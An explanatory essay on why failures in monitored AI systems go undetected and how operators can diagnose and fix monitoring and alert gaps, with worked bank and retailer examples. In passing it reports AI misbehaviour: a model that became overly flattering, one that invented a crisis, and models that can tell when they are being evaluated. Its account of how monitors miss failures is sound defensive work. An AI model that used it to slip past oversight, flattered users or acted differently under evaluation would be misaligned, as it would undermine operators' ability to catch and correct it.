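# Detection gaps in monitored AI systems: why failures go unnoticed and how to build controls that catch them

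## What a detection gap is, and the three kinds

Organisations that run AI systems usually monitor them with software that records what the systems do and automated checks that alert staff when something in those records looks wrong. Even so, a failure can continue for days or weeks before anyone at the organisation notices. A detection gap is the reason the organisation's own controls did not bring such a failure to someone's attention. There are three kinds: no control covered the failure (an absent control), a control should have covered it but produced no alert (a control that failed to fire), or a control produced an alert that nobody read in time (an unreviewed alert).

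A hypothetical retailer runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds, using a stored copy of the retailer's help pages to look up the rules. The retailer cuts its refund window from 60 days to 30, but nobody updates the copy, so the assistant keeps telling customers they have 60 days. Its answers arrive within two seconds, the servers have spare capacity, and every request returns HTTP 200, the standard web code for success. Three weeks later, an accounts clerk asks why so many customers are disputing refused refunds.

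Ordinary server monitoring would show nothing wrong here. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, Google's chapter on monitoring its own services, recommends four measures above all others: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the service is). Google counts a success code returned with wrong content as an error, but adds that only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole service, can detect it. Because an assistant can phrase the same wrong answer in many ways, such a test has to judge meaning.

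In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call such failures silent, as opposed to loud ones that produce error codes, crashes or timeouts. They ran into one while stress-testing a gateway, the software that passes requests between an application and several AI providers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second process erased the first one's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation. Every request returned HTTP 200, and latency, error rates and server health did not change. Pandey and Singh noticed the bug only because they were also scoring how consistently the model kept to its persona, and the scores dropped. They also claim that the most severe failures in the gateway layer are silent, but their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, which is too few to establish this.

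Language models can also turn an error into readable prose. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug added an error page to the material the model was given to summarise. The model invented a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face and wrote a confident analysis of it, which the system sent to its user as a routine digest. In Wu's 22 incidents, people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu studied a single system with a single operator and selected incidents that had a silent phase, so the figure may not hold for other systems and can't be used to estimate how common silent failures are.

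*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between 2020 and early 2024, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Part of the difference may be because the AI services were less mature, since almost half were still in development or preview. But engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other kinds of service, and bad model output was often reported by users.

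### What there is to watch

The retailer could have tested its assistant thoroughly before launch and still missed this failure, because the answers were right at launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives more general reasons why checks before release cannot replace monitoring in use. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated. The report sorts monitoring in use into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The retailer monitored operations (whether the service was up) but not functionality (whether the assistant still did what it should).

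Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, defend monitoring AI systems against the objection that it is better to restrict what they can do. They argue that restrictions depend on predicting the failure, whereas monitoring exists for failures that nobody predicted. This seems only half right, because a monitor also depends on someone's guess about what trouble will look like, and where nobody made the guess there is usually no monitor.

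The raw material is telemetry: the logs, transcripts and measurements that a monitor reads. For an AI system it can come from several places.

- Outputs are the answers themselves. They would have revealed the wrong refund window, provided that something compared them with the current policy.
- Tool actions are what the system does through other software, such as editing files, running code or issuing refunds. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of such "action" tools among those that AI agents use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.
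- Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a model produces on the way to an answer or action. A monitor that reads it may find an unsafe plan before the system carries the plan out.
- Hosts and networks are the computers that the system runs on and the connections they make. Their records can show activity that the transcripts leave out.
- User complaints reach failures that the operator's own records may not show at all. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that when harm is spread thinly over many people, detection can depend entirely on reports from those affected.

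Timing matters as well as source. Sidhu and colleagues describe AI providers as working in layers: fast classifiers screen conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and providers periodically review pooled logs for patterns. One reason for the layers is to save computing power. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier analysis for the small share that looked risky.

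### The signal chain

A monitor examines telemetry, and may be a fixed rule, a statistical test or a model reading transcripts. A detection control is the whole arrangement of a defined check for one kind of failure and an alert to a person or system that must respond. A script that compared the refund periods in the assistant's answers with the retailer's live policy page would be a monitor. It would become a detection control once its warnings went to a support manager whose job included dealing with them.

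The table follows the signal through a version of the case in which the retailer does have this control.

| Link | What should happen | If the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant quotes the old refund window, and this leaves some trace | Absent control |
| Telemetry | The system stores the transcripts | Absent control if nobody planned a check on them; control that failed to fire if an existing check lost its feed |
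| Monitor | The script compares answers with the policy page | Absent control if there is no script; control that failed to fire if the script is broken or looks for the wrong thing |
| Alert | The script creates a warning | Control that failed to fire |
| Delivery | The notification tool sends the warning to the manager | Unreviewed alert |
| Queue | The warning waits among others | Unreviewed alert |
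| Reader | The manager opens it | Unreviewed alert |
| Decision | The manager sees that the answers are wrong and tells an engineer | Response failure |
| Action | The engineer refreshes the stored copy | Response failure |

SpecterOps' *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019), a security company's account of how organisations detect intrusions, divides much the same path into five stages: collection, detection, triage, investigation and remediation. Each stage works on the output of the one before it and passes on less. Millions of recorded events become hundreds of alerts, and triage reduces those to perhaps a few dozen leads or fewer. A blockage at any stage leaves the later ones with too little to work on. SpecterOps finds that security teams tend to blame collection, although most already store enough data to start with and do not use all of it.

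### Telling the three kinds apart

A control was absent if, before the failure began, nobody could have named a check that covered this failure in this part of the system, however much data the operator had stored. SpecterOps often sees this after a simulated attack, when the defenders find the event in their records and say they saw it, even though they had no rule that would turn it into an alert.

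One of Wu's incidents is harder to classify. A component could not find a file it needed and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log line. On Wu's description, this was an absent control rather than an unreviewed alert. Google defines an alert as a notification intended for a human and pushed to a queue, an email address or a pager, whereas a log line that nobody has to read is telemetry.

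Some missing controls are harder to add than others. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates "incidental" blindness, where a suitable monitor could work on the available signals but nobody has deployed it, from "structural" blindness, where nothing computed from those signals can distinguish the failing system from a healthy one. The retailer's blindness is incidental, since the script needs only the transcripts and the policy page. The paper's structural example is a bug in a widely used library for training models. The bug corrupted the training calculation, but the usual curves looked healthy, and it went unnoticed until a contributor compared the code with another model's published specification. The boundary between the two kinds is not very firm, because somebody could have scheduled that comparison as a routine check. The distinction is still useful for deciding whether to switch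 on a known monitor or find a new source of evidence.

A control failed to fire if a check that should have covered the failure existed but sent nothing while the failure ran. Sometimes the monitor is broken. In Wu's system, a text-processing tool failed on invalid characters and stopped the monitoring script for seven days, and 67 other checks had been running empty commands for months. At other times the monitor works as written, but its rule is wrong. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to writing alert rules, gives the example of a rule that fires only when errors have stayed high for ten minutes. A service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten never triggers this rule, even though each failure uses up almost 12% of the errors the service is allowed in a month.

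An unreviewed alert is a gap in which an alert about the failure existed, but nobody opened it while there was still time to act. The alert may have arrived late or not at all. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams handle incidents, reports a notification that reached responders four hours late because the notification tool was misconfigured, and observes that teams may test such tools less well than the systems the tools support. The alert may also have arrived in a queue that held more alerts than the staff could read.

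*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) gives partial evidence of how common each kind is in ordinary cloud services. It covers incidents at Microsoft that monitors missed or caught late and that led the company to repair its monitoring afterwards. In more than 40% of these cases no relevant monitor existed, and in about 30% a monitor existed but had faulty logic or lacked the right data. Absent controls therefore seem to have been the larger problem, at least in this sample.

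The study does not let us estimate how common the third kind is. Microsoft's *Intelligent monitoring*, a summary of the same work, lists six causes of missed incidents: missing signals, missing monitors, improper coverage, improper alerting logic, buggy monitors and inadequate documentation. The list does not include alerts that nobody read. Ganatra and colleagues also label an alert a false alarm if engineers did not investigate it, so they would count a correct alert that everyone ignored as the monitor's error.

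### Where detection ends and response begins

In a response failure, someone reads the alert but misjudges it or doesn't pass it to anyone who can act. SpecterOps has seen this with clients who had a rule for the technique its testers used. The rule fired, but the analyst marked the alert as a false positive because they didn't know enough about the technique to tell a malicious request from an ordinary one.

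SpecterOps would say that no detection took place, because it counts an attack as fully detected only if somebody goes on to remedy it. That standard is reasonable for judging a whole security programme but less helpful for choosing a repair. A better rule would not have helped that analyst, and SpecterOps recommends documentation that explains what each alert looks for and how to judge it. An unopened alert needs a different repair, such as fixing alert delivery, reducing false alarms or giving staff more time. If the retailer responded to a misjudged warning by adding another monitor, the same manager would receive more warnings without being any better able to judge them.

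The three kinds are not always easy to separate in practice. Google notes that people who receive too many urgent alerts begin to second-guess, skim or ignore them. An ignored alert goes unreviewed and a skimmed one can lead to a response failure, but both result from the same overload. Classifying a gap shows where the signal stopped, but the reason still needs investigating.

### The basic measures

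Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and gives the wrong refund period in 50 of them. The base rate, how often the failure occurs in the relevant activity, is 0.5%. The monitor examines a random 4,000 conversations, so its coverage, the share of relevant activity it examines, is 40%. About 20 of the wrong answers should be in that sample. If the monitor flags 15 of them, its recall, the share of the failures it examined that it flagged, is 75%.

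Suppose it also flags 199 of the 3,980 harmless conversations in the sample, a false positive rate of 5%. The manager then has 214 alerts, of which 15 are real, so precision, the share of alerts that point to a real failure, is about 7%. A 5% false positive rate leads to such low precision mainly because the base rate of failures is low, with harmless conversations outnumbering wrong ones by 199 to one.

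Not everyone calculates recall over the same set of events. Google's guide to alert rules uses all significant events, including those the monitor never checked. By that definition, the retailer's recall is 15 out of 50, or 30%, which is coverage multiplied by recall in the narrower sense (0.4 × 0.75). A supplier could therefore correctly advertise 75% recall while the retailer correctly measures 30%.

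Time to detect runs from the start of the failure until the operator recognises it. In the original case that was three weeks. On Bajaj's rough scale, detection is immediate if an alert fires within minutes, delayed if discovery takes hours to days, and silent if the failure surfaces only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Google's "detection time" ends earlier, when the notification goes out. If the script sent its warning after 40 minutes and the manager opened it on the fourth day, Google's detection time would be 40 minutes, although customers would have received wrong answers for more than three days.

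## How to diagnose why a failure ran undetected

Time to detect measures only how long a failure ran. To find where detection failed, an investigator builds a timeline of the failure and checks, for each control that might have caught it, whether the control covered this failure, whether it fired, and who opened the alert.

AI operators have no settled procedure for diagnosing why a failure went undetected. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Raunak and Cihon (2026) ask whether existing incident response guidance is sufficient for AI, and propose separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The operator usually has to make the diagnosis itself, because outsiders often lack the necessary information. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell,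 Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which leave out the activity logs and system details that an investigator needs.

### Fix six times

The timeline has six entries:

1. The failure begins, when the system first does the wrong thing.
2. The first trace appears in any record, even one that nobody had reason to read.
3. A control creates the first alert.
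4. A person first looks at the failure, because of the alert or by some other route, such as a complaint.
5. Someone makes the first decision about what to do, including a decision to do nothing.
6. Containment: the harm stops, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

A long delay before the first trace suggests that the operator was not collecting the right telemetry. A delay between the trace and the alert means that either no control covered the failure or one failed to fire. If the delay falls between the alert and the first human review, the alert sat unreviewed, and any later delay is part of the response. A blank entry, such as an alert that never went out, is also a finding.

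The timeline ends with containment because finding the cause can take much longer. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, warns that understanding why an AI system went wrong can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a plan for what to do with it in the meantime. Investigators can often date a failure without being able to explain it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the release date was clear, but OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

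The first practical step is to stop any automatic deletion of records, which may otherwise be gone before anyone can examine them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that operators keep a log of changes to the model and its surrounding software, along with the inputs and outputs of the model and of every component around it, including filters and classifiers, with timestamps and version numbers. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

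An empty record needs checking too. The longest failure in Wu's collection was a backup that failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Wu's tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

### Did a control cover this failure in this workload?

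A workload is one part of what the system does, such as customer conversations in one language or refunds above a certain amount. A control may cover a failure in one workload but not in another.

The control's written purpose and its settings on the day the failure began show whether it was meant to catch that failure. Both records should date from before the failure, because people who know what went wrong may remember a control as broader than it was. Showing that the service had working monitors isn't enough, because they may have been built to find other failures. Chen and colleagues counted about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported in Microsoft's generative AI services, against 74 in its other cloud services. A few monitors seem to catch most of these incidents in the AI services, but that is little evidence of whether the services would detect failures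 those monitors weren't built to find.

Wu asked whether a system's daily audit, as it stood before each of 15 incidents, could have caught the failure. It could not have caught any of them, although it might have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the failure involved something that none of the checks had ever covered. Most of these look like missing controls. However, the people who judged the incidents had also built the system, and no independent reviewer checked the result.

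### Did it run, receive the data and cross its threshold?

If a control did cover the failure, the investigator needs its run history, a count of the records it examined, and the scores it produced. The run history alone can mislead. The 67 empty checks in Wu's system ran on schedule and passed each time. In the same system, a summary function counted checks marked "fail" but not those that had crashed and were marked "error", so the daily report showed everything in order. Comparing the number of conversations a monitor examined with the number the system handled would expose many problems of this kind.

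Change records show whether a silent monitor was broken or somebody had silenced it. In 1997 Korean Air Flight 801 crashed on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. A radar-based system should have warned air traffic controllers about the plane's low altitude, but it gave no alert. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, attributes the missing alert to an intentional settings change that blocked low-altitude alerts across practically all of Guam's airspace. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's accident summary, *Boeing 747-300*, the agency had made the change because of concerns about the system's reliability.

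### Where did the alert go, and who opened it and when?

Delivery receipts show whether an alert arrived, the queue's access log shows who opened it, and the staff rota shows whether anyone was assigned to read it. An "acknowledged" mark may not mean that a person read the alert, because software can acknowledge alerts automatically.

The investigator should also keep the alert exactly as the reader saw it. In Wu's system, an evening digest failed on two consecutive days, and the alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The actual cause was that a backup AI provider's free allowance had run out. The provider's original reply included that information, but three pieces of software in turn had stripped it out. If a person reads such an alert and does nothing, that counts as a response failure, but the obvious fix is to reword the alert.

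The three questions lead to nine common sub-causes:

| Sub-cause | What happened | Record that confirms it | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The monitor ran without some or all of its telemetry | The monitor's input count beside the system's own count | Failed to fire |
| Wrong scope | The monitor skipped this language, product or tool | Filter settings and written purpose on the day | Absent if the purpose excluded this workload, otherwise failed to fire |
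| Threshold too high | The monitor measured the failure, but the score stayed under the limit | Stored scores | Failed to fire |
| Broken rule | The rule crashed or looked for the wrong thing | Error log and replay test | Failed to fire |
| Alert suppressed | A setting stopped the monitor from creating alerts | Suppression settings and change log | Failed to fire |
| Monitor switched off | Someone stopped it, or nobody restarted it | Run history and change log | Failed to fire |
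| Dead channel | The alert went to an abandoned address or through a broken tool | Delivery receipts | Unreviewed alert |
| No owner | The alert arrived where nobody had the job of reading it | Staff rota and access log | Unreviewed alert |
| Backlog | Someone was reading the queue but did not reach this alert in time | Queue length and opening times | Unreviewed alert |

Two of these categories have unclear boundaries. If an alert exists but a filter holds back the notification, the alert counts as unreviewed because the problem is delivery. If the operator formally retired a monitor before the failure, the control counts as absent because nobody was still relying on it.

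### Using a replay test

When the records don't show whether a control was absent or failed to fire, a replay test can help. The investigator restores the monitor with the rule, threshold and filters it had at the time, and runs it over the stored records of the failure. If the monitor is a language model, this means using the same version and preferably running it several times, because its answers may vary.

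It helps to rerun the monitor in stages, starting with only the data it received at the time. If it now fires, the rule was sound and something else stopped the alert, such as a suppression setting or a monitor that was not running. If it doesn't fire, the investigator supplies the complete records and removes any filters. An alert at this stage points to missing data or wrong scope. If there is still no alert, the rule or threshold could not detect the failure, and the investigator uses the control's written purpose to decide whether the control failed to fire or was absent.

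The replay should also establish whether an alert would have come early enough to matter. The Guam investigation did this. According to FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces the safety board's findings, the warning system would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact had it been operating as originally intended. The board judged that this was enough time for the radar controller to tell the tower, for the tower to tell the crew, and for the crew to avoid the accident. The board's full *Aircraft Accident Report* lists a simulation of the warning system among its tests. If the warning would have sounded only four seconds before impact, restoring it would still have been sensible, but its absence would not have explained the crash.

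### A worked example

A hypothetical Canadian bank has an assistant that answers customers in English and French. On 4 March 2026 the bank drops its $12 fee for transfers abroad. Staff update the assistant's English reference file but forget the French one, so the assistant keeps quoting the fee to customers who write in French.

The bank has two controls that might catch this. Every morning a drift check compares the fees quoted in the previous day's conversations with the live price list and alerts the engineers to any difference. It reads only English conversations, a limit set in its design note from the previous autumn. The complaints software sends an urgent ticket to a queue when three customers complain about the same fee within a week, but the team that used to read this queue disbanded in January.

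| Entry | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure begins | 4 March | Change record for the price list |
| First trace | 4 March | French transcript quoting the $12 fee |
| First alert | 9 March | Urgent ticket in the complaints queue |
| First human look | 20 March | Access log: an analyst searching for another ticket opens this one |
| First decision | 23 March | Message from the assistant's product manager |
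| Containment | 23 March | Settings change that stops the assistant answering fee questions in French |

The failure lasted 19 days. The investigator replays the drift check over all conversations from the period, and it produces no alerts because its filter discards the French ones. After the investigator removes the filter and adds the French words for the fee, the check fires on the morning of 5 March. The investigator classifies this as an absent control because the design note never listed French conversations as covered. If the note had listed every customer conversation as covered, the same filter would have made this a control that failed to fire, and the bank would also have reason to check whether its other controls match their descriptions.

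The complaints rule worked, creating a ticket on 9 March and delivering it to the right queue, where it stayed unopened for 11 days. The access log shows no regular reader since January, so the sub-cause is that the queue had no owner. Reducing the number of tickets in the queue, which had reached 46 by then, would not have helped.

There was also a response failure. The analyst who found the ticket on Friday 20 March forwarded it to the bank's website team, which saw that the website showed the correct price and sent the ticket back. The ticket didn't reach the product manager until Monday.

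Going by the timeline, the absent control accounts for the first 5 of the 19 days, the unreviewed alert for the next 11, and the response failure for the last 3. This split is a poor guide to what the bank should repair, because the drift check was still ignoring French while the ticket sat unread.

It is better to estimate how many days each repair would have saved on its own. Suppose the bank's engineers normally open alerts within one working day and can switch off a faulty answer themselves. A drift check that covered French would have alerted them on 5 March, and they would have ended the failure by 6 March, saving 17 days. If the queue had instead had an owner who opened the ticket on 10 March, and the response had still taken three days, the failure would have ended on 13 March, saving 10 days. Making both repairs would have saved 17 days, not 27, though a queue with an owner would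 still be useful for failures that the drift check misses.

### Comparison with an existing taxonomy

Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* sorts AI system failures into six classes. One of them, the "operational" class, covers similar problems and has four sub-classes: nobody configured an alert for the failure, nobody wrote a runbook (instructions for responding to it), an alert fired but reached the wrong team or no team, and nobody tested a change before release.

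The bank's drift check belongs in the first of these sub-classes, which corresponds to an absent control. Its complaints ticket fits under escalation breakdown, although that sub-class mixes unreviewed alerts with response failures. A missing runbook is a response failure. A missing pre-release test helps explain why a failure reached users, but not why it stayed unnoticed afterwards.

The operational class does not cover a control that failed to fire. Bajaj puts broken measurement in a separate "evaluation" class, which covers absent or misconfigured monitoring. An investigator using the taxonomy could therefore put an absent control in either class.

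The taxonomy is a reasonable checklist, but it gives no evidence of how often operational failures happen. All six operational examples are synthetic, and Bajaj rightly leaves them out of the frequency figures. The paper also calls the class entirely silent in one place and "delayed" in another. One example, a change in output length that a team discovered three weeks later in a review of support tickets, is labeled "delayed", although it is silent by the paper's own definitions. Counting operational failures in real postmortems would not completely solve the frequency problem. Pandey and Singh argue that postmortems under-represent silent failures, because people can write up only the failures they have found.

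### The objection to single causes

This kind of investigation is often criticized for encouraging people to look for one root cause when failures usually have several. J. Paul Reed, writing in ACM Queue in 2019, studied how software teams use the documents they write after incidents. In an industry survey, 91% of respondents saw collecting a list of fixes as the core purpose of writing them. Reed thinks this list gives false comfort, because completing it may only protect a team against an event that would never have recurred. At the company he observed for three months, engineers learned more from discussing how the system really worked and what pressures each team had been under.

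I find the criticism persuasive as far as it concerns single labels.

 

Forcing each incident into one category can hide a detection gap. One of Bajaj's cases is a slowdown in Amazon's Alexa assistant that took 11 days to reverse. Bajaj and a second annotator both noticed that the delay suggested a monitoring gap, but each filed the case under infrastructure because that was the primary failure. In the study by Ganatra and colleagues, annotators disagreed mostly about repairs that included several changes, and they resolved these disagreements by choosing the major change. Some incidents counted under either missing or faulty monitors may therefore have involved both.

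Each control should get its own verdict, because several can fail for different reasons in the same incident. Wu describes a nine-hour outage during which three independent alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked two notification channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second check logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was working. An operator given a single label for the outage would not know to repair all three.

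The safety board took the same approach in its Guam findings, naming the crew's errors as the probable cause and the captain's fatigue, the airline's training and the silenced warning system as contributing factors. It also found that a separate cockpit alarm had worked and that the first officer had correctly called for the crew to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly. The accident therefore involved both a suppressed alert and a response failure.

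### The objection from hindsight

The other objection is that signals look obvious only after the event. An investigator who knows about the French reference file can go straight to the transcripts that mattered, but on 4 March they were a handful among thousands. *Failures and Fixes* observes that foresight is limited, and that teams add and retune their monitoring as they review each incident. This can also do harm. Ganatra and colleagues found that Microsoft's service owners often created monitors ad hoc from the fixes agreed after an incident, and that these monitors contributed to large numbers of alerts that nobody could act on.

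An investigator can test a proposed alert by running it over records from the 90 days before the failure and having someone check whether each resulting alert points to a real problem. This shows whether the alert would have had tolerable precision, because it includes the harmless occasions on which the same signal appeared.

It would be unfair to blame anyone at the bank for not spotting the failure in French-speaking customers' fee disputes, even if those disputes began on the first day. An alert whenever such a customer disputed any fee would have fired 1,080 times between 4 December and 3 March, or 12 times a day, and only 6 of the alerts would have pointed to a wrong answer, a precision of about 0.6%. Extending the drift check to French would have produced 12 alerts in the same period, 3 of them real. That is a precision of 25%, and the engineers would have had to read only about one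 alert a week.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how long each alert takes to check and how much harm a missed failure would do. The bank should set its limit before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever figure its preferred rule achieves. If the 90 days contain no real failures, any rule that fires will have zero precision, so the number of false alarms per week is more informative.

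The test still involves some hindsight, because the investigator chose the rule knowing what had gone wrong. It can show that an alert would have been practical, but not that a sensible person would have thought of it beforehand or that the rule will catch the next failure. In Wu's audit, the checks added after the 15 incidents would have blocked at least half of the same class of failure in 13 cases, although the earlier checks had fully caught none of the original failures.

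An operator that deletes transcripts after 30 days can't test a proposed rule on 90 days of past transcripts. It could keep a reviewed sample for longer, where privacy rules allow, or run the rule for 90 days without sending anyone its alerts. The second option delays the repair, so it suits failures the operator can contain in some other way meanwhile.

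## How false alarms and limited staff leave alerts unread

The bank's complaints ticket sat unread because its queue had no owner. Alerts can also go unread in a queue that has an owner, if more arrive than staff can open. This easily happens with AI systems, because software examines activity much faster than people can. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software does most of the detection, while people still do much of the investigation and response.

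### Why a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them contain a real failure. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate examines every session. It flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. The operator gets about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real, so precision is about 0.9%.

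Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relationship. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of sessions that are real failures and are flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. When failures are this rare, precision is roughly *b* × *r* ÷ *f*. Raising recall from 90% to 100% therefore improves precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas halving the false positive rate almost doubles it.

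Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% would then produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so at most about 2% of alarms would be real. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, even if the software caught every intrusion.

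Axelsson compared this target with published test results. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour missed it by a wide margin. The best detectors of known attack patterns came close, but he was unsure whether they would do as well outside the tests.

Axelsson assumed his base rate rather than measuring it, and the 10 failures in a million sessions are also an assumption. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact number, because precision would still be only about 8% with 100 failures a day.

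It depends much more on what the monitor counts as one item. Suppose the 0.1% applies to each message, and a session contains 50 messages. If the errors are independent, the monitor will wrongly flag almost 5% of harmless sessions, or nearly 49,000 a day. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) similarly finds the problem less severe when software classifies whole network sessions rather than individual packets of data. An operator comparing two monitors should therefore check whether each false positive rate is per message, per session or per some other unit.

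### What five reviewers can read

The operator has five reviewers who can each read 60 alerts a day, so together they read 300 of the 1,009, or about 30%. If they choose alerts at random, they find about 2.7 of the 9 real ones on average, and the backlog grows by about 709 a day.

The table compares this with four possible changes.

| Change | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Alerts read | Real failures read |
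|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 9 | 300 | 2.7 |
| Examine only half the sessions | 505 | 4.5 | 300 | 2.7 |
| Double the reviewers to ten | 1,009 | 9 | 600 | 5.4 |
| Cut the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01% | 109 | 9 | 109 | 9 |
| Raise the threshold, so that recall falls to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.029% | 296 | 6 | 296 | 6 |

Halving coverage doesn't change the number of real failures that reviewers read. Once the monitor covers about 30% of sessions, it produces as many alerts as they can read. Covering more sessions adds real and false alerts in the same proportion, so the 300 alerts they read contain no more real failures than before. The exception is extending coverage to activity where failures are more common, which would improve precision.

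Cutting false positives tenfold lets the reviewers read every alert, find all 9 real ones, and still have time for another 191 alerts a day.

The last row is a less obvious improvement, because the less sensitive monitor misses more failures, but it more than doubles the number of real failures that someone reads about. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of attackers who misuse a computer's own tools, argues that it is better to have analysts sift through more false positives than to risk missing a real attack. That is good advice if the analysts have time, but here they don't. While the queue is full, raising the threshold helps as long as it reduces the false positive rate by a larger proportion than it reduces recall.

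### The chance of detection

For any one failure, the chance of detection is:

coverage × recall × share read in time

In the original example this is 1 × 0.9 × 0.30, or about 27%, if the reviewers open the 300 alerts soon enough to act. With half the coverage, reviewers read about 59% of the alerts, and the result is again about 27% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.59).

Multiplying three figures gives the exact share of real failures that are flagged and read in time: the share of failures the monitor examines, the share of those it flags, and the share of those flagged that someone reads in time. Operators seldom know these figures, so they use substitutes that depend on further assumptions. Using the share of all activity monitored assumes that failures are equally common in the activity the monitor skips. Using recall from a test assumes that the test failures resemble those in live use. Using the share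 of all alerts read assumes that reviewers are equally likely to open real and false alerts.

The formula also assumes that each failure produces at most one alert and that readers recognise every real alert they open. If they recognise only 80% of them, the chance that the operator recognises a failure falls from 27% to about 21%. The difference is due to response failures.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, proposes that companies plant flaws in their AI agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. This measures the whole chain at once and avoids multiplying figures from different sources, but the result still depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones.

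### From a backlog to a waiting time

Whether someone reads an alert in time depends on how long it waits. Little's law, which Little, in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved in the early 1960s, relates the average number of items in a queue to the rate at which they arrive and the average time they spend there:

average number in the queue = arrival rate × average time in the queue

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a woman who keeps about 160 bottles of wine and buys about eight a month. She has no record of when she drank each bottle, but dividing 160 by eight shows that she keeps one for 20 months on average. In the same way, if a queue holds about 600 unread alerts and 300 arrive each day, an alert waits two days on average.

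Little's proof requires a queue that is stable over time, so it does not cover one that grows by 709 alerts a day. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* shows that the relationship also holds exactly over a finite period, but the average wait can then be misleading. Over the first ten days, the queue in the example holds about 3,545 alerts on average. Dividing by 1,009 arrivals a day gives an average wait of 3.5 days, but this leaves out any time that alerts spend waiting after day ten.

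To estimate how long a new alert will wait, it is more useful to divide the backlog ahead of it by the number of alerts people read each day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, uses this calculation for a queue that reviewers read in order of arrival. Each day's backlog is the previous day's plus new arrivals minus the number reviewers can read, and it never falls below zero. After ten days the backlog is about 7,090 alerts, so at 300 a day a new alert will wait almost 24 days. Limiting reviewers' workload protects them from overwork, but the backlog can still grow without limit.

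The order in which reviewers read alerts therefore matters. If an alert is useful for only three days and reviewers start with the oldest, every alert that arrives after about the first 30 hours will be too old by the time they reach it. They will still read 2.7 real failures a day, but none of them in time. If they instead read a random 300 of each day's new alerts and let the rest expire, they can read 30% of them in time. Nobody will ever read the other 70%, so the operator should record those alerts as unreviewed rather than closed.

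### The review cadence a control can sustain

How long an alert can wait depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a faulty AI agent sends five wrong invoices an hour, and the operator can correct up to 240 before customers start paying. The operator then has 48 hours to contain the failure. If the monitor runs every 12 hours and a fix takes six, the alert can wait at most 30 hours.

Reviewers who read 300 alerts a day can read 375 in 30 hours, so a new alert will miss a 30-hour deadline if more than 375 are already waiting. The original monitor creates a backlog of that size in about 13 hours. At that rate, reviewers can't keep meeting any fixed deadline for reading every alert.

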